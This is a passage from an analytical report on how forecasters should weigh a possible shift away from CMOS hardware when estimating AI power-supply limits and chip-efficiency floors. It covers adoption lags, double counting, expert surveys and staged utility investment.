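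The upper end is hard to believe, because no device first shown between 1963 and 2006 has displaced CMOS. If the chance had been 10% a year, a 43-year gap would have had a probability of about 1%, and at 5% a year, about 11%. An annual chance of 1–5%, with a middle value of 2%, fits the record better. Over ten years, that is a chance of about 18%, with a range of 10–40%.

This estimate depends on which cases count as successes. Counting CMOS as a better transistor instead of a new device would reduce the number of successes from two to one, and counting FinFETs as new devices would raise it to three. The 1940s were also an easy time for a new device to succeed, because vacuum tubes were bulky and unreliable. On the other hand, AI companies now spend far more on computing than anyone did then, which gives inventors a stronger financial incentive.

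Estimating from the share of candidates that succeed is riskier. Two of the table's five device cases succeeded. If each of the four laboratory device candidates had an independent 40% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 87%. But 40% is probably too high, because the failures in the table are famous ones that large companies backed, and many others have been forgotten. With a 10% chance each, the probability falls to 34%.

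Architecture shifts are more common. GPUs and then tensor cores each changed AI computing within about a decade, which suggests a roughly 5–10% chance of such a shift each year. The measured efficiency trend of 30–40% a year already includes gains from these shifts, so adding the full chance of a shift to that trend would count some of the gains twice.

### The adoption lag

The five successful cases took 9 to 34 years, with a median of 22. These lags probably overstate how long new devices take, because historians trace a successful technology back to its earliest ancestor. The first demonstration is often a crude device that nobody could have used.

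Starting from the first version that did useful work, or from the first complete prototype, shortens most of the lags:

| Technology | Later starting point | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | First transistor computer, 1953 | 7 |
| GPUs for neural networks | Stanford's results, 2009 | 9 |
| FinFETs | Berkeley's version, 1999 | 16 |
| CMOS | First commercial chips, 1968 | 17 |
| EUV lithography | First full-scale prototype, 2001 | 19 |

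The median is now 16 years. A different bias makes both tables too optimistic, since they include only technologies that eventually succeeded. Neither median counts technologies that have gone 30 years without wide use, such as optical computing.

A reasonable estimate is that a new device takes 10–25 years, with 16 as the middle, to go from its first serious demonstration to doing a large share of AI's work. An architecture shift that uses existing factories could take less than ten. At a 16-year lag, a device that reaches that share in 2036 would have had its first serious demonstration around 2020, so any device shift within the next decade will almost certainly come from hardware that already exists in a laboratory.

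Most of the delay comes before the first sale. Scanning projection printers, an early kind of optical lithography, took the largest share of their market four years after launch, according to Semiconductor Digest. Intel sold its first FinFET chips in 2012, and its main rivals were making their own by 2015. A product on sale to data centres at a competitive price would therefore be a much better early sign than another laboratory record. Wide use would probably still be three or four years away, and longer if customers had to rewrite their software.

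## Giving a hardware shift its weight in a forecast

A possible hardware shift should barely affect a forecast of the power-supply limit, which may be only a few years away, but it deserves more weight in a forecast of the CMOS floor. Past hardware changes and the state of today's candidates suggest a 15–20% chance that AI will run largely on a new kind of device before conventional chips stop improving.

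### Leave it out, extend the trend or add a probability

Many forecasters leave out possible hardware shifts. Smith and colleagues do so because they could estimate breakthroughs only by speculating. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can tell how much energy or computing new kinds of AI algorithm would need, which makes forecasts beyond such a change "quite vacuous". Leaving a shift out is sensible when the limit is close, but over a decade or more it amounts to giving the shift a probability of zero, and readers may not notice. The model that Bessasparis and colleagues use for American data centres has seven adjustable inputs, such as the share of projects that developers finish, but chip efficiency is not among them. They do recommend a separate scenario in which better technology slows demand.

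Other forecasters extend the long-run efficiency trend and use it to represent future hardware shifts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, for example, is subtitled "Extrapolating current trends". The risk is that the extrapolation has no built-in limit. At 40% a year, the trend passes the central estimate of the CMOS floor in 2038, and every later point assumes a device that no factory yet makes in volume.

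A forecaster can also add a separate probability for a hardware shift. Readers can then see the assumption and replace it with their own. This risks double counting, because a trend measured across the GPU years already includes a shift.

### Double counting

In data from Coroamă and colleagues, accelerator efficiency grew 49% a year with the V100's jump included and about 30% a year without it. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about four, so the error from giving a hardware shift the wrong weight can be large.

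Suppose a forecaster expects an even chance of another fourfold jump in the next ten years, in line with the 5–10% yearly chance of an architecture shift. On a logarithmic scale, an even chance of a fourfold gain is worth a factor of two:

| Trend used | Ten-year gain from the trend alone | With the chance of a jump added |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (V100 jump removed) | 14-fold | 28-fold, or 39% a year |
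| 49% a year (V100 jump included) | 55-fold | 110-fold, or 60% a year |

The top row comes to almost exactly Epoch AI's 40%, so a forecaster who uses 40% has already given architecture shifts about the right weight and should add nothing more for them. The bottom row counts the V100 twice. Using 60% instead of 39% would bring the CMOS floor forward from 16 years after the H100's release to 11 and delay the power-supply limit in the earlier illustration by about nine months.

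To avoid double-counting, a forecaster can list the hardware shifts that happened while the trend was being measured and add a probability only for kinds that are missing. All the chips in the GPU-era trends are CMOS, so those trends contain no device shift, and it is reasonable to add a chance of one. Koomey's long trend starts with vacuum tubes and does contain device shifts, so adding a chance of another would count them twice.

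Developers' claims can cause a similar error when they use an old baseline. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) projects gains of 10 to 100 times over 2020 CMOS chips for one class of hardware that commercial chip factories could make. If AI chips have become 40% more efficient each year since then, they are already about 7.5 times as efficient, which leaves a gain of 1.3 to 13 times. Some candidates are already part of the trend, such as neuromorphic chips built in digital CMOS. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) points out that these chips cannot pass the limits of CMOS devices.

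### The chance that a shift moves the date

A new device changes the date of a limit only if three things happen:

P(shift moves the date) = P(proves itself) × P(widely adopted before the limit) × P(savings not consumed by extra use)

A device counts as proven when a complete system does useful AI work with much less energy than the GPUs available at the time. Each probability is conditional on the earlier events in the formula. Because the probabilities are multiplied, one near zero makes the overall chance negligible.

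If adoption takes ten years, a device proven tomorrow will not do a large share of AI's work until about 2036. A power-supply limit three to five years away would arrive long before then. The chance of adoption in time is therefore zero, and multiplying it by the chance of a breakthrough gives zero even if the breakthrough is certain. The device could still ease the shortage later.

The CMOS floor leaves more time. If efficiency improves 30% a year, chips reach the 200-fold floor around 2042, 16 years from now. With a ten-year lag, any device that proves itself within the next six years arrives in time. If the yearly chance is p, then:

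chance of arriving in time = 1 − (1 − p)^(years to the limit − adoption lag)

This covers both proof and adoption. Yearly chances of 3%, 5% and 10% give about 17%, 26% and 47%.

Rebound, the extra use that follows an efficiency gain, matters only for some questions. If there is an even chance that it consumes the whole electricity saving, the three results fall to about 8%, 13% and 23%. But it doesn't affect a forecast of when chips will stop becoming more efficient, because the device lowers the energy per operation however much people compute. For total electricity demand, Xie and colleagues argue that an efficiency breakthrough often widens the range of forecasts, because it both lowers the energy each service needs and speeds up adoption.

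The result is very sensitive to the lag:

| Yearly chance | 7-year lag | 10-year lag | 13-year lag | 16-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| 3% | 24% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 37% | 26% | 14% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 47% | 27% | 0% |

The historical middle values are a 16-year lag and a 2% yearly chance, so a ten-year lag and a 10% yearly chance are both optimistic. The chance of a shift within the window also depends on when chips reach the floor. If efficiency improves 40% a year, they reach it in 2038, and the window shrinks from six years to two. Yearly chances of 3%, 5% and 10% then give only a 6%, 10% and 19% chance of a shift.

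### Candidates already partway

The table counts only devices that have yet to be shown, but some of today's candidates may already be several years into their lag. Suppose that the chance of a successful device being first shown has been a steady 2% a year. With a 16-year lag, devices that come into wide use between now and 2042 were first shown between 2010 and 2026. With a ten-year lag, the window is 2016 to 2032. Either window is 16 years long and has about a 28% chance of containing a successful device.

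That is somewhat too high, because the candidates closest to market are visible. A device tends to come into wide use three or four years after a competitive product appears, so one that will be widely used by 2030 should already be on sale to data centres, and none is. Removing the four years to 2030 leaves a 12-year window and a chance of about 22%. The same method gives 15% for a floor in 2038. That 15% would fall to 8% with a yearly chance of 1%, and rise to 34% with a yearly chance of 5%.

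This way of counting also applies to the power-supply limit. If that limit arrives before the end of 2030, a new device will almost certainly not delay it.

### Published odds and expert surveys

Metaculus, a website where forecasters enter probabilities for future events, has a question about optical circuits that multiply tables of numbers: *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* In December 2024, 96 forecasters put the chance at 13%, with a range of 5–21%. By November 2025 the forecast had fallen to 7%. If the chance per year had stayed the same, having one less year would have lowered the forecast only to about 11%, so the forecasters had also become more doubtful. The question covers whether the technology is proven and widely adopted, but not whether it saves energy, since optical chips could be everywhere without reducing electricity use.

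GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a set of expert expectations from a Geneva foundation, is much more optimistic. GESDA expects photonic hardware to become a mainstream AI technology within five years. Within 25 years, it expects photonics to replace conventional hardware in several important tasks and AI to move to neuromorphic technology. GESDA attaches no probabilities to these expectations, so they cannot go into the formula. The researchers who chair the panel work in these fields, so they may know the technology well but overrate its prospects.

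Japan's science-policy institute, NISTEP, surveys thousands of experts about every five years using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions twice and see the group's first answers before the second round. The topics in NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019) included a device that uses a single spin to carry information, with a speed and low power use that CMOS cannot match. For the group of electronic devices that includes this one, the experts mostly expected technical success in 2030–2035 and use in Japan in 2035–2040. For a palm-sized quantum accelerator, they expected technical success in 2035 and use in Japan in 2038.

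The experts forecast a gap of at most five to six years between technical success and use for any of the 101 topics in the survey's materials and devices field, against a historical lag of about 16. Part of the difference arises because NISTEP counts a technology as in use once people can buy it as a product or service, which can be well before it does a large share of the work. The experts may also have been too optimistic.

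The record of earlier surveys supports some discount. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that about 70% of the topics in Japan's first five surveys had come true at least in part. Twenty years after the first survey, only 28% of its topics had fully come true, and for the fifth survey the figure was 10%. The surveys looked 30 years ahead, so some topics still had time left, but a forecaster who treated every expected date as certain would have been badly wrong.

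A single confident forecast can be wrong. Fudzilla's *Chips that mimic the brain and kill off GPU based AI* (2020) reported that Gartner expected neuromorphic chips to be the main architecture for new, advanced AI by 2025 and to displace GPUs. In October 2025 the Uptime Institute (2025) still classed neuromorphic computing as an emerging technology. Neither Gartner's forecast nor the surveys allowed separately for extra use.

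### Demand growth moves the date more

For the power-supply limit, time spent improving the estimate of compute growth will improve the forecast far more than time spent on laboratory devices. In the earlier illustration, compute growth of 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold brings the limit forward by about 14 months. A new device that made whole sites ten times as efficient would delay the limit by 3.3 years, but even a 2% chance of such a device adds less than a month of delay on average.

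The date when chips reach the CMOS floor depends on how fast efficiency grows. Growth of 30% a year instead of 40% delays it by about four years. Demand doesn't change the date, but it determines how much the floor matters. If AI's power use kept doubling every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would pass 3,800 GW by the end of 2032, more than the world's average electric power use today. The doubling therefore has to stop about a decade before chips reach the floor in 2042.

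Nobody knows how fast AI's power use will grow. Growth of 10% a year from 2025 to 2042 would take it to about 150 GW, and growth of 30% a year would take it to about 2,600 GW. This seventeenfold range is larger than the effect of a tenfold hardware gain, which has perhaps a one-in-five chance of arriving in time.

### Publishing a range of dates

A single date hides all of this. RAND's *AI Energy* calls single-point predictions insufficient and recommends strategies that work across several plausible futures. A useful forecast gives a range of dates, with the assumptions behind each one, and keeps the two limits apart. The table does this for the earlier illustration, with its arbitrary 240 GW ceiling, and for the floor:

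| Limit | Assumptions | Date | Chance that a new device is in wide use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Compute ×3.3, efficiency ×1.4 a year | mid-2028 | near 0 |
| Power supply | Compute ×2.8, efficiency ×1.4 | end of 2028 | near 0 |
| Power supply | Compute ×2.0, efficiency ×1.4 | late 2031 | 2% |
| CMOS floor | 25-fold room, efficiency ×1.4 | 2032 | 4% |
| CMOS floor | 200-fold room, efficiency ×1.4 | 2038 | 15% |
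| CMOS floor | 200-fold room, efficiency ×1.3 | 2042 | 22% |

The last column uses a 2% yearly chance of a shift and assumes no new device comes into wide use before the end of 2030. Keeping this chance separate avoids the common mistake of averaging the shift into the date. If a shift has a 15% chance and would delay a limit by ten years, the average delay is 18 months, but the actual delay would be either ten years or zero.

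The assumptions should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. For the power-supply limit, the forecaster should state whether the gigawatts are capacity or average use and whether the ceiling includes gas plants built on site. For the floor, the forecaster should state the number format. Both forecasts should also name the past hardware shifts included in the efficiency trend.

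### What the errors cost

Forecasts of power demand guide spending on power plants and lines, and customers can pay for forecasting errors for decades. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest extended a twenty-year trend of 7% yearly growth in electricity demand. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants to meet the forecast demand. Demand fell far short of the forecast after the energy shocks of the 1970s, and only one plant was finished. In 1983 the organisation announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of its bonds. Some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced electricity, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

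Customers pay because a utility spreads its fixed costs over the electricity it sells. Bessasparis and colleagues express this as:

price per kilowatt-hour ∝ variable costs + fixed costs ÷ electricity sold

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh a year, so its fixed costs are 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then builds plants and lines to supply 10 TWh a year to new data centres, which adds $500 million a year to its fixed costs. Fixed costs stay at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if the data centres arrive, but rise to 7.5 cents if they never do, which adds $250 a year to the bill of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

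A forecast that is too high can raise prices before anyone builds anything. In some regions, the grid operator buys generating capacity in advance through auctions called capacity markets. Xie and colleagues explain that overestimating demand raises the price in these auctions, while underestimating it lowers the price and makes a later shortage more likely.

Underbuilding carries risks too, from emergency purchases of electricity to blackouts. On 14 and 15 August 2020, California's grid operators ordered utilities to cut off customers, partly because a heat wave had pushed demand above the level planners had prepared for. Nearly half a million people lost power. Underbuilding also leaves AI companies with chips they cannot power.

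Contracts can move the cost of overbuilding to the companies that cause it. Utilities can require deposits or minimum payments like AEP Ohio's. In Louisiana, Meta has agreed to cover the costs of three gas-fired units totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar power for a single campus.

### Committing in stages

When a large change is possible but unlikely, a plan for the average suits neither outcome. If there is a 15% chance that power needs will fall by half, the expected need is 7.5% lower. Building 7.5% less would cause a shortage if the shift did not happen and would still leave far too much capacity if it did. It is better to build what every plausible case requires and decide on the rest later.

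Waiting has a price, so it helps to know when it pays. Suppose that a utility can build everything now, or build half now and decide on the other half in a few years, when building will cost a fraction m more. With probability p, the second half turns out to be unnecessary. Building in stages is cheaper on average if:

m < p ÷ (1 − p)

Waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the cost by less than about 2% when p is 2%, or 25% when p is 20%. A hardware shift alone therefore justifies very little waiting over the next few years. But building in stages also protects against cancelled data centres and a slump in AI spending, which are much more likely, so protecting against a hardware shift as well adds almost no cost.

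Investing in stages works only if the warning comes before the money is spent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build. A new device takes about as long to go from its first competitive sale to wide use, so utilities can wait for that sale before cutting back orders for gas plants. An overhead transmission line takes more than ten years and a nuclear plant can take nearly twenty, so planners have to approve these based on needs that appear in most scenarios. A plant needed in seven of nine scenarios is probably a safe choice.

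Xie and colleagues recommend planning models with many decision points, where each investment can respond to what planners have learned by then. But each added decision point multiplies the number of possible futures the model must track, which makes the model slow to update just when new information is arriving quickly.

### Signs that should change the weight

A forecaster can update the chance of a shift with Bayes' rule, which works on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

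new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the sign if the device will succeed ÷ chance of seeing it if the device will fail)

If a device has a 15% chance of success, its odds are about 0.18. Evidence that is three times as likely for a device that will succeed as for one that will fail raises the chance to about 35%. Another laboratory record for energy per multiplication is almost as likely for a device that will fail, so with a ratio of 1.2 it raises the chance only to about 17%.

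Efficiency measured by outsiders is much better evidence. The test should cover the whole server, including lasers, converters, memory and the host computer, and should run a current language model against the newest GPU at equal accuracy. A tenfold advantage in such a test would justify a large increase in the weight. Most optical work is some way from being tested like this. In May 2026 NEDO, a Japanese agency that funds energy and industrial research, described optical neural networks as still at the simple design stage and proposed a feasibility study on whether they can run transformers.

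Volume orders show that a buyer has done its own tests and trusts the results. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, a chip with a tenfold advantage breaks even at 137,000 units. An order of that size would be only about 2% of the accelerators shipped in 2024, but it would be far more informative than an investment in the start-up that makes the chip. Repeat orders would be even more informative, since a large company can afford to buy one batch as an experiment.

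Software support matters because customers won't rewrite their programs for a chip that may disappear. A good sign would be a new device that runs existing models through PyTorch without special work by its maker's engineers. Neuromorphic computing is a long way from this. GESDA reports that the field lacks shared software frameworks, which keeps research fragmented and makes models much harder to build than conventional ones.

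Slower progress in GPUs should also raise the weight, because a rival's lead would last longer. Several more years of 40% GPU gains should lower it. It should also fall if developers miss their own deadlines or move from optical processors to optical links. If no competitive new device is on sale to data centres by the end of 2030, the chance of one coming into wide use before a 2038 floor falls from 15% to about 8%.
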